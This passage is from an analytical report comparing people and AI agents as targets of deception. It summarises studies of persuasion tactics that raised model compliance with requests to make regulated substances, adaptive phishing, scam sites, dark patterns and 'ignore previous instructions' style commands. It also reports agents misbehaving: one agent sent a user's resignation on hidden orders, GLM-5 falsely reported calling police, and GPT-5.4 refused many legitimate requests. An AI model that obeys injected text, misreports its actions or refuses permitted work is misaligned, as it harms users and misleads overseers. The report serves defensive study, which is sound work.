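OpenAI had made a shorter version of the comparison in December 2025, when it wrote that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", is unlikely ever to be fully solved (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw, which is that a model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from an attacker's. People can learn to spot scams, but only the vendor can repair the model. The article says the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

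One of OpenAI's examples from December supports the objection. A user asked an agent to write an out-of-office message. While doing so, the agent followed hidden instructions in an email and sent the user's resignation to the CEO. An employee might believe a false email, but would be very unlikely to submit someone else's resignation because a stranger's email told them to.

The objection is right about the flaw, but fixing it wouldn't end deception. Suppose Tarn Lane's assistant always knew that Peter Oduya's message was only an email and that Joan alone gave the orders. It would no longer obey a command in the email to forward the client list, but it could still believe a false statement that Fenwick Homes had changed its bank account, and so could Joan. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Schneier (2026), *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, similarly argues that better role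 perception in models won't end the problem, because even people have never come close to recognising roles infallibly.

The March post partly answers The Decoder on responsibility, since it asks developers to limit the damage from attacks and doesn't rely on users to spot them. But OpenAI's guide still gives users some responsibility by telling them to give specific instructions and check each confirmation carefully.

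### Testing persuasion on models

*SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, defines its social-engineering class as attacks that give the model a reason to comply, such as a claim to be an administrator, an urgent deadline or a threat. These are also standard ways of deceiving people.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, measured how well such reasons work. They tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was one of the researchers. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, each set to reason before answering. The researchers asked for help making one of six regulated substances, chosen because the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. For each principle they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length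 and tone, and ran 500 conversations per combination:

3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 prompts × 500 = 126,000 conversations

Another language model graded the answers as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. These figures include partial compliance, so they don't mean that half the conversations produced a usable recipe (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*).

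| Principle | Example of the persuasive cue | Control | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist is asking | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already answered a milder request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has written out notes for the model | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | The system is about to restart | 54% | 63% |
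| Social proof | Other students commonly ask this | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | The user's sister is asking | 23% | 45% |

Commitment produced about a third of the total increase. It is thought to work on people because they want to act consistently. The explanation may be simpler for a model, which continues whatever text it has, and that text now includes an answer to a similar question. The researchers warn against ranking the principles, because small changes in wording made a large difference. Knowledge at Wharton reports that for one steroid, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% when "your sister" did.

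The models seem to have learned whose opinions usually matter to people. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model was more likely to follow an instruction if a survey of people supported it, but that a survey of AIs had no effect.

Newer models seem harder to persuade than older ones. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the team's preliminary study, found that persuasion more than doubled GPT-4o mini's compliance, from 33% to 72%. The 2026 increase was much smaller, but the earlier study used easier requests, such as getting the model to insult the user, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. According to Meincke and Shapiro, newer models comply much less once they detect a tactic. To create time pressure, the researchers had to hide a restart countdown among dull technical data. All three models in the main study are small, and their makers have since released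 stronger ones.

The experiment tested whether a user could talk a model out of a refusal. An attacker who writes to Joan's assistant isn't its user and may ask for something that looks routine. The results therefore don't show how well persuasion works in an email.

### Deceiving agents at work

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested agents that handle email and can report a message, reply, click a link or provide information. Six agents recognised every phishing email in a sample from public collections. The researchers then had one model write new phishing emails from a set of instructions while another repeatedly revised the instructions. They kept the revisions that worked better against a particular agent. Four of the six did much worse against the new emails, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did about as well as before.

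The researchers labelled 180 of these tests by the persuasion principles in the email and calculated the correlation φ between each principle and the agent's failure to detect the attack. The value of φ ranges from −1 (the two never occur together) through 0 (they are unrelated) to 1 (they always occur together). Attacks were somewhat harder to detect when the email was framed as continuing existing work (φ = 0.24) and somewhat easier when it used authority (−0.15) or urgency (−0.20).

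Those correlations are weak, so the researchers also changed the emails' framing directly. GPT-5.4 detected 25% of the original emails, 58% after the researchers removed the appeal to existing work, and 100% when they replaced it with authority and urgency. These rates match about 3, 7 and 12 out of 12, so each batch may have contained only 12 phishing emails. Still, the results fit Meincke and Shapiro's observation that obvious pressure can backfire.

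In one of the successful emails, a supposed colleague thanks the recipient for some test results, mentions a discussion on Thursday, and asks for an access token to finish the job. This approach, which also works on busy employees, makes the token seem like a minor detail of work the recipient has already agreed to.

Requests that grow in small steps work on agents too. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of a simulated person's money, messages and other apps. A second model impersonated people the user trusted and chatted with the agent over many turns. A typical attacker asked for a ¥50 registration fee and later for ¥3,000 or more. The agents often judged each payment separately and didn't consider the growing total.

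Some attacks involve little persuasion. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a bill with an attacker's payment details in place of the real ones. GPT-5 flagged the account number as odd and requested confirmation, but it still used the details in its work. A filter can look for phrases that try to override a model's instructions, but this bill looked like the documents the agent was supposed to act on, and an accounts clerk would have had much the same difficulty with it.

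### Text that would not work on a person

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan in Schneier on Security, describes a hypothetical drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it, but language models have obeyed similar requests.

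Some recent models still obey blunt commands that would make an employee suspicious. In a second version of their experiment, He and colleagues added such commands to the attackers' messages, including orders to ignore safety rules. This raised the success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 68.8% on the Chinese tasks, but lowered it against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%. Opus apparently recognised the commands as signs of an attack, as an employee would. Because GPT-5.4 resisted persuasion alone better than Opus but did much worse when the attacker added commands, a firm that tested only one kind of attack could choose the wrong model.

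Attackers can also use text that means nothing to people. An adversarial suffix is a string of characters, often gibberish, that a program finds by trying many changes and keeping those that make the desired output more likely. Other methods imitate the model's own reasoning or fill the context window with invented examples of a model complying. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) combined such methods with human persuasion principles. Adversarial suffixes appeared in 24.5% of the successful attacks, and imitation reasoning and invented examples in 23.8% each, but these shares don't show how often each method works. The most productive combinations included a suffix or imitation reasoning alongside an appeal to consistency or to what other people do.

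A person who checks a web page or an email for signs of manipulation may therefore find nothing, because the text is hidden or looks like a formatting error.

### What an employee can draw on

If Joan doubts an email from Oduya, she can ring him on the number she already has. She can ask a colleague, notice that he doesn't normally write that way, or remember last month's warning about fake invoices. The assistant can check an email using only its tools and the text in its context window.

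An agent is much harder to deceive when it can check claims through a second channel. In the easier *SEA* tasks, the agent could contact the user's relatives, who would truthfully deny the attacker's story. Attacks succeeded far more often when the researchers closed those channels, though the attackers in these harder tasks also knew more about the user, which probably accounts for some of the increase. In the hardest tasks, accomplices answered the agent's enquiries and confirmed the lie.

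But the agents rarely used the channels they had. On the Chinese tasks, they checked about 14.5% of suspicious claims on average, and no agent checked more than 31.6%. Clorox says that Cognizant's staff also had a checking procedure and skipped it. A developer who gives an agent a way to contact people still has to make sure the agent uses it.

How much an assistant knows about colleagues also depends partly on what it can access. The *AgentPhishing* email mentioned a discussion on Thursday, as did OpenAI's example. Joan would know whether she had been there. The agents in *AgentPhishing* saw only the email, but an assistant connected to her calendar could look for the meeting. With several years of her mail, it might find details about Oduya that Joan had forgotten, but it could not learn from the mail what he sounds like on the phone.

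Joan can also remember a warning from one day to the next. Without stored notes, the assistant starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, and Kellogg points out that a model doesn't grow suspicious when an attacker keeps trying. People also tend to stop and ask someone when a request feels wrong. Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes Schneier and Raghavan as calling the lack of this "interruption reflex" a deficiency in engineering. GPT-5's question about the account number suggests that some models have a limited version of it.

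Joan might also be careful because a mistake could embarrass her or get her fired. An agent has no job to lose, so its employer can't rely on fear of consequences to keep it careful. Attackers can still use threats to influence its output. *AttackEval* (2026) explains that models aren't actually threatened but may respond to threatening language with patterns they have learned.

People have weaknesses of their own. They get tired, and may scrutinize a caller less at the end of a long shift. A criminal can also bribe an employee or threaten their family, and better training in spotting lies won't help then because the employee knows what they are doing. Employees also differ, so a trick that fails on one may work on another, whereas identical copies of a model share the same weaknesses.

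### Mapping employees onto agents

In *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations*, Kürtz (2026) describes factors that affect how employees handle security, including motivation, knowledge, fatigue and company culture, and proposes counterparts for some of them in an agent. An employee's role corresponds to the system prompt, and company culture to alignment, which is training meant to make a model behave as its makers intend. Just as employees avoid security procedures that are hard to use, an agent may prefer a malicious website that is easy to read over a legitimate one behind a login. Guessing by an employee corresponds to hallucination, in which a model invents an answer. Kürtz doesn't test these mappings, but other studies provide some evidence on the first two.

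If a system prompt works like a role, telling an agent that security is part of its job should change what it does. When He and colleagues added safety instructions to the system prompts of two models, the attack success rate on the Chinese tasks fell from 61.8% to 36.9% for GLM-5 and from 18.1% to 0.6% for GPT-5.4. The share of suspicious claims that GLM-5 checked rose from 15.3% to 31.8%.

The comparison with employees holds so far, but the new instructions had side effects. GLM-5 made more false claims about its own actions, such as saying it had called the police when it had called nobody. The number of such claims rose from 187 to 221 across 160 tasks. The researchers conclude that the model was replacing real checks with talk, but this is hard to reconcile with the increase in checking. GPT-5.4 made fewer false claims, but like an overcautious employee, it refused more legitimate requests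 in a separate test (55%, up from 45%).

The comparison with an employee fails when the attacker adds blunt commands. With the safety instructions, GPT-5.4 resisted persuasion almost perfectly, but attacks that included commands still succeeded 45.0% of the time. A caller can mislead a bank clerk but can't cancel the clerk's job description by saying it no longer applies. A model's system prompt is text in the same context window as the attacker's message, and the model may follow either one.

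The comparison between an organisation's culture and a model's alignment has some support. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models first learn social patterns from human writing and that human feedback then rewards polite, cooperative answers. An organisation that always praises staff for being helpful could similarly make them easier to deceive. But the researchers say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models, and they didn't compare the same model before and after feedback training, which would test their explanation better.

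Even if that explanation is correct, alignment differs from culture in who controls it. Joan's manager can thank her publicly for questioning a strange request, and her colleagues will learn from it. The assistant's vendor trained the model before Tarn Lane bought it, for customers with very different needs, and praise in the office won't change the model. Kürtz also suggests collaboration between agents as a counterpart to culture. That may be a closer match, because agents can influence one another after deployment, though harmful instructions spread this way in the worm experiments.

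### Using the comparison in design

OpenAI's comparison is most useful for deciding what an agent should be allowed to do. A firm that wouldn't let a new temp send client files to unknown addresses shouldn't let an agent do it either. This rule works whether the agent is manipulated by a lie, a hidden command or a string of gibberish. The comparison also helps with false invoices and invented meetings, where a person and an agent both need an independent way to check the claims.

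The comparison with an employee is a poor guide to what can deceive an agent or how data can escape. For example, someone who asks what controls a temp would need could miss the leak through web addresses, because a temp who opens a page doesn't normally send client data to the page's owner. OpenAI has a separate safeguard for this leak, Safe Url, designed to detect when an agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party.

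The comparison also encourages too much confidence in instructions. Telling a model to ignore suspicious requests can help, as it can with staff, but a developer can't assume that the model will give that warning more authority than the next email it reads.

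## Who is deceived more often, people or software?

Most studies of deception test either people or software. A fair comparison gives both the same tasks and counts their failures the same way. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) does this for manipulative websites, where software agents fell for the tricks about twice as often as people.

### The same websites for people and agents

A dark pattern is a website feature that steers visitors into doing something they didn't intend. For example, a florist's checkout page may have the most expensive delivery option already ticked. Dark patterns aren't prompt injections, because they target human customers and contain no hidden commands to a model.

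Cuvin and colleagues assembled 700 tasks, such as buying a bouquet for under $30. They used saved copies of real websites for 100 tasks and had a model generate websites for the other 600. Each site had a dark pattern that a careful visitor could avoid. An attempt counted as a failure if the dark pattern worked. For example, an order with the right bouquet failed if it also included a vase nobody had asked for.

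Six agents tried every task ten times. Four used the same simple software with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two were separate browser agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. The researchers also recruited 200 people with web experience, who made 1,600 attempts in total. They got the same instructions as the agents and no warning about dark patterns.

On the generated sites, the dark patterns worked on people in 31.0% of attempts and on agents in 59.6–78.5%, depending on the agent. On the real sites, the figures were 33.4% for people and 55.0–71.4% for agents. The paper's summary gives a rate of over 70% for agents, but o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below that on both sets. Without the dark patterns, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks on the generated sites, so the tasks themselves weren't too hard.

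The gap varied with the type of trick on the generated sites:

| Dark pattern | Example | Worked on people | Worked on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | An extra item is already in the basket | 54.5% | 50.0–86.2% |
| Urgency | A countdown timer | 22.7% | 50.0–87.5% |
| Misdirection | A confusingly worded question | 23.3% | 47.4–65.6% |
| Social proof | A notice that many people are viewing the item | 17.7% | 60.0–94.1% |
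| Obstruction | Signing up is easy and cancelling is hard | 44.0% | 85.7–100.0% |
| Forced action | The site demands an unnecessary account | 33.8% | 45.5–72.2% |

People missed unwanted extras slightly more often than the best agent, but they were much better at ignoring claims about other customers. Agents sometimes failed even after identifying the trick. One correctly interpreted a double negative in a question about sharing personal data, then chose the answer that allowed the sharing.

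The generated sites may be slightly biased against agents, because the researchers tested the dark patterns on an agent during development. The real sites are better evidence of a gap between agents and people, because companies designed the patterns on them for people.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the gap may differ for the stronger models now in use. Cuvin and colleagues expect more capable models to do worse. Across four sizes of the same Qwen model, the failure rate rose from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more raised its rate from 37.6% to 71.2%. With little reasoning, it closed a pop-up advertising an air fryer, calling it "classic marketing". With more reasoning, it also closed the pop-up, but later took the ad as a sign that the air fryer was worth buying and chose it.

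Part of this trend may simply reflect smaller models failing before they can be manipulated. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, and an agent that never reaches the checkout can't buy an unwanted item. Reasoning also made no clear difference to o3. Capability didn't protect these models, but the results are weak evidence that it will make later ones easier to manipulate.

*SusBench* (2025) also compared five agents with 29 people on dark patterns. It discusses whether designers could use agents in place of people to test how manipulative a website is. That would work only if agents and people fell for similar tricks, and the social proof results in *DECEPTICON* suggest that they often don't.

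### How newer agents handle fraud

Three benchmarks from 2026 tested newer agents against outright fraud, but none of them included people.

For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 websites that victims or authorities had reported as scams, including fake shops, investment schemes and job offers in 26 languages. They also rebuilt 53 legitimate sites. Each agent received an ordinary request, such as booking a rental, and started on the relevant site. The agent failed if it took the final step, usually a payment. A sign of fraud always appeared before that step, but the researchers had to add it to about half the sites because many real scams look normal until the goods don't arrive.

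The six models failed on 11% to 35% of the scam tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna doing best and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worst. They completed 94% to 100% of the tasks on legitimate sites. They failed in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

In 45% of the failures, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One noted that a site required a 200-rouble fee to release a 100-rouble bonus, and then paid the fee. These agents usually cited the user's request as their reason for proceeding, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay charges the user did not know about.

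The websites in *ScamWorld* stayed the same whatever the agent did, but Tan and colleagues tuned the phishing emails in *AgentPhishing* to each agent. The emails had to look realistic and couldn't contain commands to override the agent's instructions. In 180 tests with these emails, the six agents missed the phishing in 51 (28%) and complied in 21 (12%). An agent could miss the phishing without doing what the email asked, for example by sending a harmless reply.

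Tan and colleagues also wrote one general recipe for phishing emails and tried it on nine other models without tuning it to any of them. Four of the nine detected fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%. The other five resisted most attacks across the study, so an average for AI agents would describe neither group well.

The longer conversations that He and colleagues tested in *SEA* cover 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-5.4 played the attacker in every task and changed its approach when the agent refused. An attack succeeded if the agent transferred money without authorisation or leaked sensitive information.

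On the Chinese tasks, the attack success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small model, and averaged about 54% across 11 models. On the English tasks, which left out GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. The language also changed which models looked safest. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 18.1% of the time in Chinese and 43.1% in English, while attacks on Gemini 3.1 succeeded 52.5% of the time in Chinese and 38.8% in English.

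GPT-6 had the lowest failure rate, but like the other agents it seldom checked what the attacker told it, verifying only 13.8% of suspicious claims. It seems to have avoided losses through general caution instead. That might not be enough at a firm like Tarn Lane, where a false request to change a client's bank details could look routine.

### The effect and cost of a warning

Some of these rates fall sharply when the agent gets a simple warning. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. Across three models, failures on scam sites fell by 24 percentage points, while task completion on legitimate sites fell by only 3. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible reduced failures by just 1 point.

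The drawback was greater in *SEA*, where the safety instructions that made GPT-5.4 almost immune to persuasion in Chinese also raised its refusal rate for legitimate requests by 10 percentage points. Even without those instructions, it refused nearly half of legitimate requests, which helps explain why attackers had so little success. Most other models completed more than 86% of legitimate requests, but usually without verifying them first.

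Warnings helped less against dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues gave agents definitions and examples of the tricks and told them to avoid them. GPT-4o's failure rate fell from 78.5% to 59.6%, still nearly twice the rate for people who weren't warned. The researchers didn't report whether the warned agents became worse at using honest websites. Tan and colleagues didn't test a defensive instruction.

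The wording of the system prompt can make more difference than the choice of model. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, gave 11 models 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under ten different system prompts:

11 models × 10 prompts × 2,000 emails = 220,000 decisions

GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when prompted to put security first, and 97% when prompted to put efficiency first. The effect of a prompt change also varied by model. The same change made one model block 2.6 percentage points more of the legitimate emails, and another model 65 percentage points more.

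The best prompts told models to compare the sender's domain with the domain in the link. One of these caught 93.7% of phishing emails while blocking 3.8% of legitimate ones. But detection under such prompts fell by up to half when the sender and the link shared a domain, which an attacker can arrange by registering one. The low rate of false alarms also depended on almost all the legitimate test emails having matching domains. Tarn Lane's clients probably send many emails with links to file-sharing services and online meetings, which a model given such a prompt might block.

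### How often hospital employees clicked

The best recent evidence on people comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues. UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023, using ten different emails in all. Clicking the link counted as a failure. The hospital had set its mail filter to let the emails through, so the results measure what people do with a phishing email that reaches them.

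The failure rate depended heavily on the email. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. An email about enrolling for benefits, a fairly similar subject, fooled 7.6%.

The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups. After clicking, one group saw an error page and got no training. The other four each saw a different training page, which was either general or specific to the email, and either plain text or a set of interactive questions. Averaged over all the emails, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's, which means a trained employee was about 9.5% less likely to click. This effect is real but small, and it disappeared for the holiday email, where the failure rate was 31.0% in the untrained group and 29.9–32.0% in the trained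 ones.

The hospital also required general security training every year. Employees who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had done it more than a year earlier.

One reason for the small effect is that few people read the training. Employees completed only 24% of the sessions that followed a click, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Those who had finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click on later emails, though they may already have been more careful people. Employees who completed several plain-text sessions were more likely to click. That may reflect the employees more than the training, because only people who kept clicking received several sessions.

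UC San Diego's summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, reports that the researchers would prefer organisations to focus on technical measures. The title slightly overstates the results, since the training did prevent a few clicks.

Other studies of people give similar figures. Litvak cites click rates of about 9–20% in controlled simulations. Litvak also cites a study of 12,511 employees by Rozema and Davis (2025), in which neither lectures nor interactive training significantly reduced clicks.

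### Why the rates don't make a ranking

| Study | Tested | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues | 200 people | A dark pattern worked | 31–33% |
| Cuvin and colleagues | 6 agents | A dark pattern worked | 55–79% |
| Wu and colleagues | 6 agents | Taking the final step on a scam site | 11–35% |
| He and colleagues | 11 agents, in Chinese | Losing money or sensitive information | 17–84% |
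| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 employees | Clicking a link in an email | 2–31%, depending on the email |

Only the first two rows can be compared directly. The tests in the other rows differ too much to conclude that hospital employees are safer than the agents in *SEA* or about as safe as those in *ScamWorld*.

The choice of lure alone can change the measured failure rate many times over. The hospital would have reported a failure rate of about 2% if it had sent only the Outlook email, and about 31% if it had sent only the holiday one. Tests of agents have the same problem. Qwen3-8B failed 84.3% of the *SEA* tasks designed by people, but at most 31.3% of tasks designed by language models. Litvak compares GPT-4o-mini's 97% miss rate with click rates of 9–20% for people, but the 97% was measured with an unfavourable system prompt and on emails whose links were chosen to be hard to detect.

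Expecting a trick also changes how people and agents behave. The hospital's employees knew that it ran phishing tests, though not when, which may have made some of them more careful. When Wu and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task, the agents stopped and reported a problem only 75% of the time. When asked directly whether a website was a scam, they identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had fooled them.

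*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) was criticised in a review for not including people. According to the reply, failure rates from earlier studies couldn't be used because the tricks, websites and situations were different. A new experiment would need participants who were representative in age, education and internet use, and would have to deceive them without making them unusually suspicious. This was left for later work.

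Another difference is that the attackers in *AgentPhishing* and *SEA* adapted to the agent, while the hospital's emails were fixed in advance. The hospital study therefore doesn't show how employees would do against an attacker who spent months finding the wording that worked best on each of them.

Finally, the failures don't cause equal harm. A hospital employee who clicked a link might still have noticed the fake login page and closed it, but an agent that failed in *SEA* had already sent money or given away information. An agent that archives a phishing email without recognising it as phishing may do no harm, and Tan and colleagues count this as a successful detection.

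Tarn Lane could get a more useful answer by sending the same simulated emails to its staff and to a test copy of its assistant. With thirty employees, though, three extra clicks would raise the click rate by ten percentage points, so the firm would need to repeat the test many times.

### When the attacker keeps trying

A low failure rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can try often. Suppose each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

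1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches about 50% after 69 attempts. If better training reduced the success rate per attempt to 0.1%, the attacker would still have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts.

This matters more for an assistant than for one employee. Joan would notice hundreds of strange emails and probably tell someone. If her assistant has no memory of earlier attempts, it may treat the five-hundredth email like the first. The application could count suspicious messages and block the sender, but an attacker can use many addresses.

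The attempts may not be independent, however. If a model resists a particular email almost every time, resending it won't help much, and the attacker needs a different one. An average success rate of 1% could mean that one email in a hundred works nearly every time while the others never do. In that case, someone who picked an email at random and sent it 500 times would have about a 1% chance of success, but an attacker who found the email that worked could keep using it.

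The formula also helps interpret tests with no failures. In the public challenge described earlier, Fernando Irarrázaval's assistant withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. If those attempts were independent, p was very probably below 0.05%, because at that rate the chance of 6,000 straight failures is only about 5% (0.9995⁶⁰⁰⁰). Even at p = 0.05%, an attacker with 500 attempts would have a 22% chance of succeeding at least once.

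Repeated attempts also work on people. At the hospital, 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds avoided the first seven emails and then clicked on the eighth. Ho and colleagues conclude that a test with one or two emails will probably underestimate how many employees an attacker can eventually fool.

In their data, employees received an average of about 7.5 emails each and clicked on 12.7% of them. If each email had independently had that chance of being clicked, about 64% of employees would have clicked at least once. The true figure was lower, probably because some people clicked repeatedly (3.5% of employees clicked at least four times, and one clicked every time) while others were consistently careful.

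### A thousand employees and a thousand copies

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who each receive one phishing email a day and are deceived 5% of the time, independently of one another. On average, 50 employees are deceived each day. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so on most days between 36 and 64 are deceived. A day with more than 100 is practically impossible.

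If the people are replaced with 1,000 copies of one model that share a weakness, then in the extreme case the day's email exploits that weakness and fools every copy on 5% of days, and fools none on the other days.

| | 1,000 independent employees | 1,000 copies with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 50 | 50 |
| Failures on a typical day | 36–64 | 0 |
| Days with at least one failure | Practically all | 1 in 20 |
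| Failures on the worst day | Rarely above 80 | 1,000 |

A test that reported only the average would rate the two groups equally. The difference comes from the correlation ρ between one member's failure and another's. For a group of n members who each fail with probability p, the variance of the daily total is

n · p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

ρ is 0 for the employees and 1 for the copies, which gives the copies a standard deviation of about 218. Even a weak correlation makes bad days much worse. With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 69, ten times that of the independent employees.

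Whether one real employee is fooled isn't fully independent of whether others are. If the hospital's holiday email went to 1,000 people, it would fool about 308 of them, while the Outlook email would fool 18. Still, more than two-thirds of employees didn't fall for even the holiday email. In *DECEPTICON*, by contrast, obstruction worked on GPT-4o in 100% of attempts on the generated sites, compared with 44% for people. The phishing recipe worked on four of nine new models, which suggests that models from different makers can also share weaknesses.

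Copies of a model don't always fail together, since their outputs vary and they may have different system prompts, tools and memories. Litvak's results suggest that different instructions can make copies behave very differently. A company that gives every copy the same prompt, as many would for convenience, loses some of that variety.

Which group is safer depends on how the harm adds up. If one stolen password is enough to shut down the company, the employees are the bigger problem, because someone fails almost every day. If each failure costs a separate refund, the average loss is the same, but the copies could pay out 1,000 refunds before anyone intervenes. The copies would also keep failing for as long as the attacker reused the email that worked. Once someone found the weakness, though, the company could change the prompt on all the copies at once. It would then have to check that the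 new prompt hadn't introduced another weakness in all 1,000.

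## How do these systems change the risk from insiders?

Joan Petrie's job already lets her open Tarn Lane's client files, whereas an outsider would have to break in or deceive someone to get them. The firm has always had to trust her not to sell the files, lose them or send them to the wrong person. An AI assistant lets her do any of these more quickly, and it has enough access to cause the same harm without her.

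### The official definition

Security agencies define insiders by their access. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as any person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. The threat is that this person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The U.S. Department of Commerce defines "insider risk" in nearly the same words but counts only harm to national security. NPSA, the British government's authority on protective security, defines it as the likelihood and impact of harm from what an insider does or fails to do, so a clerk who ignores a security update for a month adds to the risk.

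TechTarget's *6 types of insider threats and how to prevent them* gives the three usual kinds of insider. A careless insider loses a laptop or emails a file to the wrong person. A compromised insider clicks a link in a phishing email and lets ransomware onto the computer. A malicious insider commits fraud. One incident can involve more than one kind. If Clorox's account of its 2023 breach is right, careless help-desk agents turned two Clorox employees into compromised insiders, though neither employee did anything wrong.

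MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, objects that "careless" is too broad a label. Its *Our Approach* distinguishes between employees who know the rule and don't care, those who make an honest mistake, and those outsmarted by a trick nobody had warned them about. MITRE argues that if a manager treats them all as negligent, the honest ones may feel helpless and stop trying to be careful.

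### Files that were safe because nobody found them

Suppose that in 2021 Tarn Lane's bookkeeper saved a spreadsheet of salaries in a folder that everyone at the firm can open. The permission was wrong from the start, but it did no harm because a colleague would have had to know the spreadsheet existed or find it by chance among thousands of old drawings and invoices.

Now the firm gives its staff an assistant that searches every file the user may open. A trainee asks how pay rises work. The search returns the passages on the drive that best match the question, including some rows from the spreadsheet. The application puts them in the context window, and the answer mentions what a colleague earns, although the trainee wasn't snooping and nobody attacked the system. No alarm goes off because the file server checked the trainee's permissions and they were valid.

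Some invented numbers show how much protection the firm has lost. Say the trainee may open 50,000 files, of which 20 should have been private, and opens 300 files a year more or less at random. The expected number of private files among them is

300 × 20 / 50,000 = 0.12 a year

or about one every eight years. A search tool considers all 50,000 files for every question, so it can find a private one on the first day if the question is close enough.

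An assistant that can search a firm's files helps a snooping employee, or a thief who has taken over an employee's account, find information without knowing what the firm keeps or where. It can also combine details from files that look harmless separately, such as a list of project codes and a memo that links the codes to clients.

The firm could instruct the assistant not to discuss salaries, but a determined user may get around this instruction, and the file would still be open to everyone. Correcting the file's permissions stops both the trainee and the assistant from reading it. However, someone has to find the wrong permissions first, and the firm may have accumulated them for years.

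### Secrets pasted into a chatbot

Employees also move information the other way, by giving it to an assistant. In 2024 Kathrin Grosse and Nico Ebert surveyed how common this and other risky habits were in the UK (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). They screened 3,270 adults chosen to match the country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week. The analysis covers 906 of these regular users, including 601 who used one at work.

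| Habit at work | Share of the 601 |
|---|---|
| Gave the chatbot text, documents or images they hadn't created | 39% |
| Connected it to another program, such as a calendar or email | 24% |
| Did both | 12% |
| Never removed sensitive details from what they entered | 19% |

Security researchers worry most about the 12% who gave a stranger's text to a model that could reach their other programs. Twenty-nine percent said they never used the chatbot with sensitive information, and 22% said they always edited it out first. The remaining 49% left sensitive details in at least sometimes. Entering passwords, bank details and passport numbers was much rarer, and at least 92% said they had never done so at work.

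Around a quarter of regular chatbot users had tried, at work or in their leisure time, to make a chatbot produce something it had refused. They cited curiosity, entertainment and a need for the information about equally often. If the same holds at work, an assistant with access to payroll data would have to resist such attempts from ordinary employees as well as criminals.

The survey relied on users' own reports, and people tend to understate habits they think they should be ashamed of. Some may also not realise that what they typed was sensitive. The survey measured behaviour but didn't trace any harm to it. It was also done before most chatbots had many tools, so the share of users who connect them to other programs may well be higher now.

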